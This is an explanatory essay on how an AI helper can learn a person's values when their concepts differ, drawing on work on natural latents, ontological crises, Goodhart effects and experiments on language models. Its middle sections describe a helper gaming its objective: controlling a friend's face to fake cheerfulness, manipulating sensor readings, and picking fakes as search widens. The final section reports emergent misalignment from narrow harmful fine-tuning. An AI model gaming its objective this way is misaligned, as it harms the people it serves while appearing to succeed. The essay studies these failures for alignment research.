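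Demski argues that Bob, the helper, loses nothing by using Alice's probabilities when his own forecasts are better, as long as she trusts those forecasts. Bob needs her prior, the probabilities she starts from, which include her views on what counts as evidence. Suppose she initially gives her friend a 30% chance of being depressed, and thinks Bob's verdict is right 90% of the time whether or not the friend is depressed. When Bob says the friend is depressed, her probability rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. If she thinks he would have said so in any case, it stays at 30%. If Bob treats his own model's output as evidence and weighs it as she would, he relies on that model exactly as far as she thinks he should.

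Learning the prior and the values together also makes one kind of underdetermination less harmful. In the earlier example of free hours, two accounts of Alice's beliefs and stakes fitted all her choices, but a helper that substituted its own forecast of 0.4 gave the right advice under only one of them. Suppose the helper instead updates each account's prior. Evidence that lowers a probability from 1/2 to 0.4 multiplies the odds by 2/3, so it lowers a prior of 2/3 to 4/7.

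| Account of Alice | Updated chance of illness | Hour free only in illness | Hour free only in health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 1/2, stakes 2 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Prior 2/3, stakes 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Both accounts now recommend arranging hours for illness. Alice's choices depend on each probability multiplied by its stake, and the evidence changes the ratio of these products in the same way under both accounts. This works only if Bob weighs the evidence as Alice would, and even then he doesn't learn how much she minds the illness itself.

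Lang and Forré give a related reason to learn more than a dictionary. If a helper's features can express everything the person's features can, the person's ratings leave at least as much undetermined in the helper's model as in the person's own, and sometimes more. In one example, a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid and presses a button, and an evaluator who sees the hand only from below rates it. A helper that allows every possible reward function can't fully infer the evaluation. The ambiguity disappears if the helper assumes, as the evaluator does, that the scene's orientation makes no difference.

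Many people dislike the idea of an AI system that uses human beliefs, which are often badly wrong. When Demski made an earlier version of the proposal, one commenter replied that they really didn't want anything like that. Demski now proposes using the prior that people would endorse on reflection, rather than one extracted from their behavior or brains. People have valued things before that turned out not to exist, and they have views about better and worse ways of coping with this. Demski wants AI systems to learn those views.

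This makes the proposal more attractive but harder to carry out. People's behavior isn't enough to determine what they believe now, let alone which beliefs they would endorse after reflection. Reflection might also lead different people to different priors.

### An agent that outgrows its ontology

A single agent can face the same problem when it learns. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, its goal may no longer be defined. Defining the goal by sensor readings would avoid this, since those don't change with the model. But the agent's builders care about the world, and the agent might learn to manipulate the readings.

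De Blanc's solution is a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. If U is the old utility function, the agent assigns a new state s the utility U(φ(s)), or an average when φ spreads s over several old states. De Blanc chooses φ and a second map in the opposite direction so that either model can stand in for the other as accurately as possible. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting it in the new model. The two models' predictions about sensor readings should also be similar.

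In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares. The best of ten computer searches matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle square about equally between the old second and third. The agent's new utility function is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

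The same map does worse with a different goal. Suppose the agent wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, which is two steps from the left end and one step from the right. In the longer corridor, the middle square is two steps from the left end, and the fourth is one step from the right. De Blanc's map gives the fourth square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. That is right if it wanted to be one step from the right end, but wrong if it wanted to be two steps from the left. The map is as accurate as before, and we know the old utility function exactly. We'd also need to know why the agent liked the third square, and neither the map nor the utility function contains that information.

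De Blanc called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) limits how much they would have to reinterpret by splitting a utility function into local terms, one for each variable in a causal model. Each term depends on its variable and that variable's direct effects. When someone intervenes to set a variable, only the terms for its direct causes need revision. If a pill makes Alice's friend sleep well regardless of mood, Alice has to reconsider only the terms for whatever normally disturbs the friend's sleep. But if the new model has no variable for depression, the term for depression no longer applies to anything, even though it may be the one she cared about most.

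### Learning that there are no ghosts

Wentworth's original example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts can seem harmless, since if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy. Demski makes it harder. He asks us to suppose that you and almost everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and that this is how you explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. A helper could still learn how you would react to the news that ghosts don't exist, so Demski adds that you wouldn't trust your reaction. You would eventually find something to believe and something to do, but you have no confidence now that it would be good. You would want to know how you'd react if you were smarter and wiser.

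Demski describes three possible reactions. To compare them, suppose Alice values honesty at 10, diligence at 6 and dancing for fun at 3, and has always justified honesty and diligence by what the ghosts want.

| Reaction to learning there are no ghosts | Honesty | Diligence | Dancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the explanation but keep the values | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Drop everything that ghosts justified | 0 | 0 | 3 |
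| Keep what she would have valued anyway | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The last row assumes she decides that she would have valued honesty without the ghosts, but that they had inflated her opinion of diligence.

Suppose Bob has recovered Alice's ghost variable perfectly. He knows what she thinks pleases ghosts and how she ranks every option while she believes in them, but he can't tell from this which row is right. In de Font-Reaulx's terms, the value of honesty is its intrinsic value plus its impact on other things she values, here the ghosts. If she has always believed that honesty pleases them, Bob can infer only the total of 10 from her rankings, and that total is the same for all three reactions. But once she stops believing in ghosts, if she has to choose between an evening of hard work and an evening of dancing, Bob should recommend work under the first reaction and dancing under the other two.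 He can't find out which reaction is right by asking Alice, because she doesn't know either.

One commenter objected that few of a person's values depend on ghosts. The commenter argued that people who stop believing in ghosts go on protecting their families, and that a mind whose values mostly depended on one variable it was bound to discard would be contrived. This plausibly predicts that most people would have the first reaction, but it doesn't answer Demski's question of whether they would be right to trust it. Another commenter suggested that an AI system should do whatever would make ghosts happy if they were real. Demski thought this would suit only people who clung to the belief despite all the evidence.

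The example matters because very little of what people value is fundamental in physics. A commenter replied that happiness and tables don't need to be fundamental for people to want more of them, and that an AI system should work out what concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and use the adjusted concepts. Demski agreed, and said the problem is AI designs that don't do this.

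### Defining the evaluation once

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Wentworth's post, thought it neglected the fact that people learn. Someone who is still learning has many hypotheses about the world, so their utility function has to make sense under all of them. Kosoy's proposal has three parts:

1. A loose ontological model has a set of states S₀ and a reward r for each state. Its rules for what happens next allow a range of probabilities instead of specifying exact ones.
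2. Each detailed hypothesis has its own set of states S and a map ι from S to S₀. When we translate the hypothesis's predictions through ι, they must fall within the range that the loose model allows.
3. The reward for a detailed state s is r(ι(s)).

For example, suppose the loose model has two states, well (worth 10) and depressed (worth 0), and leaves open how likely each is to follow the other. In one hypothesis, depression is a single hidden illness. Another has five linked symptoms, which can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and its map classifies the 16 combinations with three or more symptoms as depressed. Having four symptoms is therefore worth 0, and having one is worth 10. Alice can switch from the first hypothesis to the second without a crisis because these values were settled before she learned anything.

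Her evaluation therefore still depends on latents, but it applies to every hypothesis she might come to believe. De Blanc had imagined something similar, in which programmers specify a utility function for one ontology and a procedure translates it to all the others before anyone turns the agent on. In Kosoy's version, the loose model never changes, so every hypothesis has to fit it. If its only states are happy ghosts and unhappy ghosts, every hypothesis must include ghosts that are happy or unhappy. If it also has a state without ghosts, someone has to choose a reward for that state in advance, which the person in Demski's story doesn't know how to do.

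Kosoy also notes that some hypotheses may predict the same observations. Suppose two hypotheses have the same 32 states and the same rules, but one defines depression as three or more symptoms and the other defines it as low mood, whatever the other symptoms. The condition of someone with low mood and no other symptoms is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second. Nothing Alice could observe would favor either hypothesis, so if her prior gives the first a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3, she will always value this condition at 7. Her valuation therefore depends partly on her prior. Kosoy leaves open what a learner could achieve in such cases.

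Kosoy agrees with Demski that an AI system should use a person's prior as well as their utility function, so that running the system is rational from the person's point of view. But if the person already acts nearly optimally given that prior, a system with the same prior has little room to do better. Kosoy answers that the system can have different ways of observing and acting, such as a programmable computer that lets it consider more hypotheses than the person can.

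### Correspondences that report their own failures

Wentworth agreed with Demski that in some clear cases, such as ghosts, no correspondence exists, and that there is no obviously correct way to handle them. The best solution would therefore need an account of how people should revise their values on reflection. But Wentworth rejected the further suggestion that there is probably no general way to find correspondences. A method could work in general if it reported an error whenever it failed, instead of returning a wrong answer. If natural abstractions work as Wentworth expects, errors would be fairly rare, perhaps even for world models that come from ordinary machine learning.

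On this view, correspondence is enough for most of what people value, and reflection is needed for the exceptions. Wentworth thought that such a method, combined with a few other tools, would probably bring a system close enough to human values to correct its remaining mistakes, but would still want a better philosophical account to be confident.

Whether errors are rare is partly an empirical question. Wentworth's division of labor is reasonable if only concepts like "ghost" cause them, but it leaves most of the difficult work to reflection if "depression", "loyalty" and "honesty" cause them too.

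A method may also be unable to recognize some of its failures. It could test each variable against the conditions for a natural latent and report an error when the variable is too far from satisfying them. De Blanc's map gives a kind of warning when it divides the new middle square between two old ones. But it matches the new fourth square to the old third with near certainty, and this match misleads an agent who wanted to be two steps from the left end. An accurate correspondence does not reveal this error, because the error concerns the agent's reasons and not the match between the models.

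Demski and Wentworth also differ over what a helper may do once it has matched the person's concepts to its own. If every concept translates, Wentworth's helper can predict with its own model and evaluate the results with the person's utility function. Demski would still ask whether the person trusts those predictions. The two approaches will often lead to the same actions, because a person who knows that a helper forecasts well will usually want it to use its forecasts. The actions will differ when the helper's prediction is right but the person, even after careful reflection, has no good reason to believe it. Wentworth's helper would then act on its prediction, while Demski's would first have to give the person a reason to trust it.

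## Whether a match that holds for prediction survives action and optimization

Wentworth's helper matches a person's latents to its own and then acts on the person's evaluation. The match depends on probabilities that the person and the helper share, but the helper's actions can change them.

### Mood and displayed mood

The displayed mood is the mood that the friend's face and voice show. So far it has matched the friend's actual mood with probability 1, which means each determines the other. Both are therefore natural latents over the face and the voice, and under the isomorphism theorem they count as one latent with two sets of labels.

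Suppose Bob gets a device that controls the muscles of the friend's face and throat. The friend is sad. Bob can arrange a visit, which makes the friend cheerful with probability 0.7 and otherwise changes nothing. Or he can switch on the device, which produces a cheerful face and voice but leaves the friend as sad as before. Alice still values cheerful at 10 and sad at −5.

| Option | Value if the goal is the mood | Value if the goal is the displayed mood |
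|---|---|---|
| Visit | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Device | −5 | 10 |

If Bob's goal is the displayed mood, he switches on the device, even though his utility function agreed with Alice's in every case that could arise before he had the device. This is an inference from the theorem, and Wentworth and Lorell do not state it. Two variables that are equal with probability 1 can still differ in cases of probability zero, and a sad friend with a cheerful face had probability zero until Bob used the device.

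Only 12 of the 36 possible pairs of faces and voices occurred before. If a device altered just the face, it would produce one of the other 24, such as a cheerful face with a sad voice, and anyone comparing the two would notice. But if the device altered both together, there may be no warning, because it would produce only familiar pairs.

Alice could choose observables that are harder to fake, such as brain activity at two moments, but this doesn't solve the problem by itself. As long as mood and displayed mood never differ, any latent that determines one also determines the other. It would help if Alice and Bob had both seen cases where they differ, which are common because people act, lie and smile out of politeness. There is still a risk that a new action will separate two things that nobody has ever seen differ.

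One commenter in a discussion of alien ontologies imagined an AI system that seems to have learned to reproduce a philosopher's judgments. It might instead have learned to predict the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room, which works only until the philosopher leaves. Another commenter thought this sounded like an ordinary failure to generalize, which better methods might reduce. The first replied that the failure would occur when no people were there to check, and that experimenters can't reproduce their own absence in an experiment.

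### A match that also holds under intervention

The natural repair is to require that the match still holds when someone intervenes. Computer scientists call such a match a causal abstraction. It uses two maps: τ turns states of Bob's model into states of Alice's, and ω turns interventions in his model into interventions in hers. For every intervention i on some list, the maps must satisfy

τ(P_B(· | do(i))) = P_A(· | do(ω(i))).

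On the left, Bob works out the effect of the intervention i and translates the result, while on the right, Alice works out the effect of the corresponding intervention in her own model. The resulting probabilities must match. De Blanc's maps between ontologies had to meet a similar condition for an agent's own actions.

Displayed mood fails this test. In Alice's model, mood causes the face and the voice, so making both cheerful leaves a sad friend sad. In Bob's model, the same intervention makes the displayed mood cheerful, which τ translates as a cheerful friend.

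The test requires far more agreement than the theorems do. With 20 yes-or-no variables, an intervention can set each one to yes, set it to no or leave it alone, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. Watching the world also doesn't settle what interventions would do. Suppose one person thinks moods cause smiles, and another thinks smiling makes people cheerful. They could make the same predictions about smiles and moods for years and disagree only about what the device would do.

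The interventions may not match neatly either. Alice's "cheering my friend up" could be a visit, a drug or a brain implant in Bob's model. If these differ in some effect that Alice's model includes, such as whether the friend remembers the evening, no single intervention in her model can represent them all.

A capable agent may have to learn much of this anyway. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that learns how its environment has shifted and then makes a decision. The shifts are interventions on individual variables, or random mixtures of such interventions. If the agent decides optimally under all of them, then in almost all environments its decisions reveal the causal structure and probabilities of every variable that influences its utility. Richens and Everitt prove this by varying the mixture until the agent's best decision changes,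 then calculating the probabilities from the mixture at that point. Nearly optimal decisions reveal an approximate causal model, which becomes more accurate as the agent's losses shrink.

The result assumes that some shifts change the best decision, and that the decision doesn't affect the variables that matter to the agent's utility. It also takes the list of variables as given, so it doesn't show that Bob would divide up the world as Alice does.

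However, if mood is on the list, Bob has to model it even if he cares only about cheerful faces, because moods influence faces. He would then know that a device can change someone's face without changing their mood. His model would include mood, the variable Alice cares about, but his goal would still be cheerful faces.

*Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a later result by Richens and others. An agent that performs well enough on every goal in a rich family of multi-step tasks must contain a good estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The intervention test needs this kind of prediction. But the result assumes that the agent fully observes its environment, and no one fully observes moods.

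### What an error of 0.12 bits allows

Suppose Alice and Bob have both seen faked smiles, and the display is misleading 1% of the time. If the mood is either cheerful or not cheerful, the display then leaves at most about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. The two variables are no longer the same, but they would still count as nearly the same under the approximate versions of the theorems.

Wentworth and Lorell's example of Carol's two batches of coin flips has a bound of similar size, 0.12 bits. This is the mediation error, which is zero in the example, plus twice the redundancy error of 0.058 bits.

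The corresponding 1.6% chance of a wrong answer, which solves −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) = 0.12, assumes that the uncertainty is the same in every case. That gives the lowest error rate possible for an average of 0.12 bits. If instead 12% of the cases carry a full bit of uncertainty each and the rest carry none, the average is the same, but guesses in the uncertain cases are wrong half the time, so 6% of all guesses are wrong.

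An earlier post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, left open whether low average uncertainty about one variable given another means that the first can be computed from the second with high probability. It does, because the chance of error is at most half the average uncertainty in bits. This bound doesn't identify where the errors occur.

In Carol's case, nearly all the disagreements between her two batches involve coins that are close to fair. If the 0.058 bits were spread evenly, the batches would disagree about 0.7% of the time. Calculated from the same assumptions, the actual rate is about 1.8%. The batches disagree about half the time when the coin is fair, but practically never when it lands heads 60% of the time. A translation with a tiny average error will therefore often be wrong for someone who chooses nearly fair coins, perhaps because they make better games.

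A little noise can rule out an exact natural latent while destroying very little shared information, as with the voice that occasionally suggests the wrong mood. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* considers a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a copy that is replaced with a random bit 1% of the time. The bit and its copy still share 0.955 bits of information out of a possible 1.

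*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates the smallest possible errors for pairs of noisy measurements that follow a bell curve. If a latent accounts for all the dependence between two such measurements, one measurement alone misses close to half a bit of what both together reveal about the latent, even when the measurements are almost identical. Similarly, a second run of die rolls as long as the first halves the variance of the estimate of the die's exact bias, which adds half a bit of information however long the first run was. Alice and Bob can therefore agree almost perfectly on which side of a coin comes up more often while their estimates of its exact bias still differ.

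### When the agents' predictions differ slightly

All of this assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observables. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows what can happen if they agree only approximately. The observables are two strings of a million random bits each. Alice is almost certain that the second string is a copy of the first, and gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the strings being independent. Bob reverses these probabilities.

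The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's distributions, the usual measure of how far apart they are, is only about 50 bits. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit string, while Bob's is empty, because he thinks the strings have nothing in common. Each latent satisfies the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit under its owner's probabilities. If Bob found that the first 50 bits of the two strings matched, he would think copying as likely as not, and a few more matches would lead him to agree with Alice.

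Commenters questioned whether this is a defect. One pointed out that a short scientific paper that decides between two theories can rightly change how researchers think about the whole brain. The same commenter suggested that an agent with two incompatible hypotheses would find a separate latent for each and track how likely each hypothesis is. Alice and Bob could then each have both latents. The commenter also proposed measuring the distance between two models by whether they recommend similar actions, which would bring interventions into the definition of approximate agreement.

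Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix, which is to build the latent by resampling, or drawing each observable afresh given the others. In the example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still contain very different amounts of information, but what each value of the latent implies about the strings differs by only about 100 bits on average. They later proved a general bound for latents built this way, which grows with the number of observables and which they call mediocre.

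In 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that a published proof that resampling approximately preserves redundancy was wrong. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* replaces it with a proof that uses a different measure of error, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This divergence never exceeds 1 bit, and it is almost exactly 1 for Alice and Bob, the two agents with the million-bit strings. By this measure they barely agree, so it is not surprising that their latents differ.

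*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* takes another approach, which doesn't require shared probabilities. Two ideal learners look at the same drinks, and each tries to describe them as briefly as possible. If each finds a string that contains what the drinks have in common and omits what is specific to any one of them, a short program can turn either string into the other. A customer can then point at an unfamiliar drink, ask for one of those, and get what they expected. One commenter doubted that this avoids the problem, because both learners have to see exactly the same data.

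The argument covers a new drink if the bartender uses the same recipe as before, but not if the bartender is only trying to make something that passes for the drink. Alice is in the second situation when Bob's goal is the displayed mood.

### Searching with a slightly wrong objective

Rare errors become common when a search favors them. Suppose that 984 of every 1,000 plans Bob can think of have a 0.9 probability of really cheering the friend up and otherwise leave the friend sad. Each is worth 8.5 to Alice. The other 16 are fakes that work like the device, so they score 10 by the displayed mood and −5 by Alice's standards. Bob thinks of some plans at random and carries out the one that scores best by the displayed mood.

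| Plans Bob compares | Chance that he picks a fake | Average score by displayed mood | Average value to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 8.52 | 8.28 |
| 10 | 15% | 8.72 | 6.49 |
| 100 | 80% | 9.70 | −2.31 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10.00 | −5.00 |

Bob's objective is equally accurate in every row, but as he searches harder, his results get better by his own measure and worse by Alice's.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove general results of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They study how much true reward can be lost by choosing the policy that maximizes a learned reward function instead of the policy that maximizes the true one. If every combination of state and action has some chance of appearing in the training data, this loss is guaranteed to be small when the learned function's average error over that data is small enough. How small the error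 must be depends on how likely the rarest combination is.

For any fixed average error ε, though, some training distributions allow a learned reward function to favor a harmful policy. Suppose the policy visits only situations that make up less than ε of the data. A learned reward function could give those situations the highest possible reward and be exactly right everywhere else. Its average error would be below ε, but the harmful policy would be optimal under it. Choosing better training data doesn't always prevent this. If ε is 1.6% and there are 63 harmful policies, no two of which visit the same situations, then at least one policy's situations must make up less than 1.6% of the data, however the data are distributed.

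These worst-case results show that a disastrous reward function can have a low average error, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues find similar problems with the common precaution of using a penalty to keep the new policy close to an old one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this precaution in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the learned reward as the true value plus an error, and measure the distance from the old policy by KL divergence. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, a policy can get an arbitrarily high learned reward with no more true value than the old policy.

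For example, suppose that under the old policy the error exceeds a large number t with probability 1/t², so it exceeds a million once in 10¹² cases. A new policy that produces such a case once in 10,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 100 or more. It differs from the old policy by less than 0.004 bits, so the penalty hardly affects it.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty makes the true value rise, and it can rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested the reward models in use at the time and found errors consistent with light tails. That finding is reassuring only if the errors are also independent of the true value. Bob's error in the table is never more than 15, so it isn't heavy-tailed, but the search still goes wrong because the error is large exactly when the friend is sad.

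### How closely a helper's motives have to match

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that if an AI system's long-term goals are slightly wrong, optimizing for them extremely hard would produce a world roughly valueless by human standards. But Carlsmith thinks the aim should be a system that follows instructions and doesn't resist correction or try to take control, rather than one whose goals are safe to optimize that hard.

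Whether the match survives depends mainly on which actions the system will reject. An agent with a rule against lying checks whether the action it is considering is a lie, rather than trying to minimize the number of lies in the world or even the number it will tell over its lifetime. Such a rule doesn't have to use human concepts, and it only has to work in the dangerous situations the system actually encounters. Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers, which may be reliable enough to use even though they can fail on images that wouldn't fool a person.

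Suppose Bob follows a rule against directly altering anyone's face, voice or brain, and that his concept of altering catches 15 of the 16 fakes. One plan in 1,000 is then a fake that the rule allows. If Bob considers ten plans, the chance that he comes across such a fake is about 1%, which may be acceptable. If he considers 1,000, the chance is 63%, and he will choose the fake if he finds it, so the same concept is inadequate for the more thorough search.

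Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy, and adds that alien motives make a system's behavior in new situations harder to predict. Carlsmith also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people, and would limit the systems' abilities as well as their motives. For some jobs, such as monitoring other systems for suspicious behavior, a system might need no long-term goals.

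The results on optimization matter most when a system searches widely for whatever scores best by a recovered evaluation and nobody can correct it. Carlsmith's argument matters most when the system has narrow instructions and few dangerous options, and people can still intervene. Many useful tasks fall between these extremes. Carlsmith expects people to want systems that pursue results over years, such as making money without breaking the law, and the search for profit will then put pressure on the legal constraint.

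Rules also depend on latents. Bob can obey a rule against altering faces without knowing what any mood is worth to Alice, but he has to know which of his interventions she would call altering a face. He can't learn that by watching faces and voices that nobody has tampered with.

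## What experiments on people and language models show

No published experiment seems to test the natural latent conditions directly on a value concept such as honesty or cruelty. A direct test could check whether honesty satisfies mediation and redundancy over two witnesses' accounts of an act. Some less direct experiments vary how well a learner's concepts match people's and measure how well it learns what people value. Others train a language model on one kind of behavior and look for changes in its other behavior.

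A system may represent a concept, apply it to new cases as people would, and act on it, but evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others.

### Inferring what someone wants when they miss a shortcut

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems have to align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes this person knows what a bike lane is may conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

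The experiment used mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Blue blocks stood in the way, but some had a slightly lighter notch that a walker could pass through. Each simulated walker preferred one of the goals, and either understood notches or treated every block as solid. Each walked through three mazes. The hard case was a walker who preferred pink but overlooked the notches. It went to pink in the one maze with a way around the blocks, and settled for yellow in the other two.

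Two computer models tried to infer each walker's preference. One assumed that the walker fully understood the maze, while the other allowed that the walker might not understand notches. A simplified calculation with invented probabilities shows why this difference matters. Suppose walkers who think they can reach both goals choose their favorite 95% of the time, and walkers who think they can reach only one goal always go to that one.

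| Walker | Pink in maze 1 | Yellow in maze 2 | Yellow in maze 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, uses notches | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Prefers pink, overlooks notches | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.950 |
| Prefers yellow, uses notches | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Prefers yellow, overlooks notches | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.050 |

An observer who assumes that everyone uses notches compares only the first and third rows and concludes with 95% confidence that the walker prefers yellow. An observer who initially considers all four kinds of walker equally likely concludes that there is a 91% probability that the walker prefers pink. The models in the experiment differed in the same way, and the one that ignored the walker's concepts assigned a high probability to the wrong answer in the hard case.

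One hundred people then watched replays of the same walks. In the hard case 70% of them inferred the right preference, and in each of the other three cases 98% or 99% did. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the model that considered both possibilities, and at 0.76 with those of the other model. These correlations were calculated from only four data points, one for each kind of walker.

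So an observer sometimes has to know which concepts a person is using, though the simpler model did just as well when walkers understood notches. The observer doesn't have to share those concepts. The successful model included the concept of a notch, which the walker lacked, but it did well because it could also represent the walker's cruder picture of the maze.

Knowing the walker's concepts wasn't enough either. The instructions told participants that people always pick their favorite goal if they think they can reach it, and the models made nearly the same assumption. Without that assumption, an observer could explain the hard case as a walker who understands notches perfectly and usually avoids the goal they want, like the perverse Alice who wants her friend to be sad. The model also chose between only two pictures of the maze, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple list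 wouldn't be sufficient outside the laboratory.

They also give a limit of γR/(1 − γ)² × D on the reward an observer can lose by ignoring the person's concepts. Here R is the largest reward, γ is the discount factor, and D measures how wrong the person is about where actions lead. If γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the observer can lose at most 1.8 when the person has a slight misunderstanding with D = 0.02. If the person overlooks a notch completely, D is 2 and the limit is 180. But the total rewards from any two ways of acting can differ by at most 20 in this example, so the limit is uninformative for a mistake of that size.

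### Learning values from similarities between actions

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, studied concepts closer to the ones people care about. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, or no longer bringing wine to game nights because the host is a recovering alcoholic. Two hundred people rated the actions on ten scales, including morality, honesty and loyalty, with 20 people per scale. Another 200 rated how similar the actions were. The researchers also obtained similarity scores for all 1,225 pairs of actions from 20 language models.

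A simple learning program then used one model's similarity scores to learn the human ratings. These scores stayed fixed and determined how much feedback on one action changed the program's predictions for the others. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of ten actions and received a number close to that action's average rating. It practiced on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

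The simplest case has two familiar actions, with scores y₀ and y₁ measured from the average, and one new action that is equally similar to both. The program predicts that the new action will score

s(y₀ + y₁)/(1 + t),

where s is the new action's similarity to each familiar one, and t is the similarity between the familiar ones. If the familiar actions score −30 and −20, s is 0.5 and t is 0.25, the prediction is −20. A program that underestimates s by 0.4 predicts −4, and so treats a bad action as almost harmless. Overestimating t by 0.4 does much less damage, changing the prediction to about −15.

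The table shows how strongly a language model's scores for similarity to people correlated with the average rating of the actions the program chose.

| Rating to learn | Practice actions | New actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

Similarity scores closer to people's generally went with better choices, and for most of the scales the connection was stronger on new actions. The exception was difficulty, where Wynn and colleagues found no significant benefit on new actions. They suspect that how hard something is depends too much on who is doing it. One would also expect this of a reflective concept like "easy to understand", but enjoyment depends on the person too, and more human-like similarity scores did help with that.

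A correlation across language models could reflect some other advantage of the better models. To test this, Wynn and colleagues gradually blended people's similarity scores into each model's own, and every model's results improved. This is good evidence that human-like similarity scores cause better learning.

Even people's own scores weren't sufficient. A program that used them chose new actions with a morality rating below 50 only about 18 times in 1,000, compared with 438 for a program that judged similarity by the length of the descriptions. But for compassion, the program with human scores chose actions rated below 50 about 410 times in 1,000, although it may sometimes have had few better options. Length is also a weak comparison, because on new actions the program that used it did slightly worse than the one with human scores even when the task was to choose long descriptions.

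A close match may not be necessary either. Of the 20 models, GPT-4's similarity scores were the closest to people's, with a correlation of only 0.40. Wynn and colleagues also had nine language models, including GPT-4, play the game by reading the descriptions and past scores. Most averaged less than one immoral choice per game. How closely a model's similarity scores matched people's was only weakly related to the average rating (a correlation of 0.1). The makers of these chatbots had already trained them to follow human preferences, so they had little left to learn.

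It is also unclear whether similarity scores can be separated from values. In a preliminary simulation, Wynn and colleagues calculated the ideal similarity scores from the morality scores themselves, so the "concepts" already included moral judgments. Byrnes suggested that human brains also group things partly by how good or bad they seem. If people call theft and fraud similar partly because both are wrong, a program trained on their similarity scores learns some of their values along with their concepts. The improvement would then be real, but it wouldn't show that neutral concepts make values easier to learn.

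Wynn and colleagues designed the program to choose actions that it predicts people will rate highly. A language model can predict people's ratings well and still choose other actions.

### When narrow training spreads

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) found that training a language model to do one harmful thing, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. The effect didn't appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Later researchers traced the effect to a few features, which are patterns of activity in the model.

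One explanation for why bad training in one area changes a model's behavior in others is that the training shifts a general variable for good and bad behavior. If so, the model has grouped together many of the things that people call bad, and a helper built on it might need little further instruction about what to avoid. But the same variable could shift the model toward either good or bad behavior, so finding it wouldn't show that the model will behave well.

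In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers produced the effect by training the language model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. They then steered the model toward honesty by adjusting its internal activity along a direction they had found before this training. Depending on the steering method, its honesty score rose to 79.4% or 74.6%, well above its original level, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 24.2% or 20.8%.

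The bad training evidently made the model less honest without removing its direction for honesty. This is clear evidence that a system can act less on a representation it still has. It is weaker evidence that the model's concept of honesty matches the human one, because a higher score on one test doesn't show how the model would classify ambushes, or traps that make ants carry poison home.

The results also count against the simplest version of the good-bad explanation, in which honesty and the rest of the model's good behavior depend on a single variable. If that were true, raising honesty above its original level should have removed the other misbehavior too, but more than half of it remained. The honesty direction might overlap with a more general variable, which would explain why steering removed some of it.

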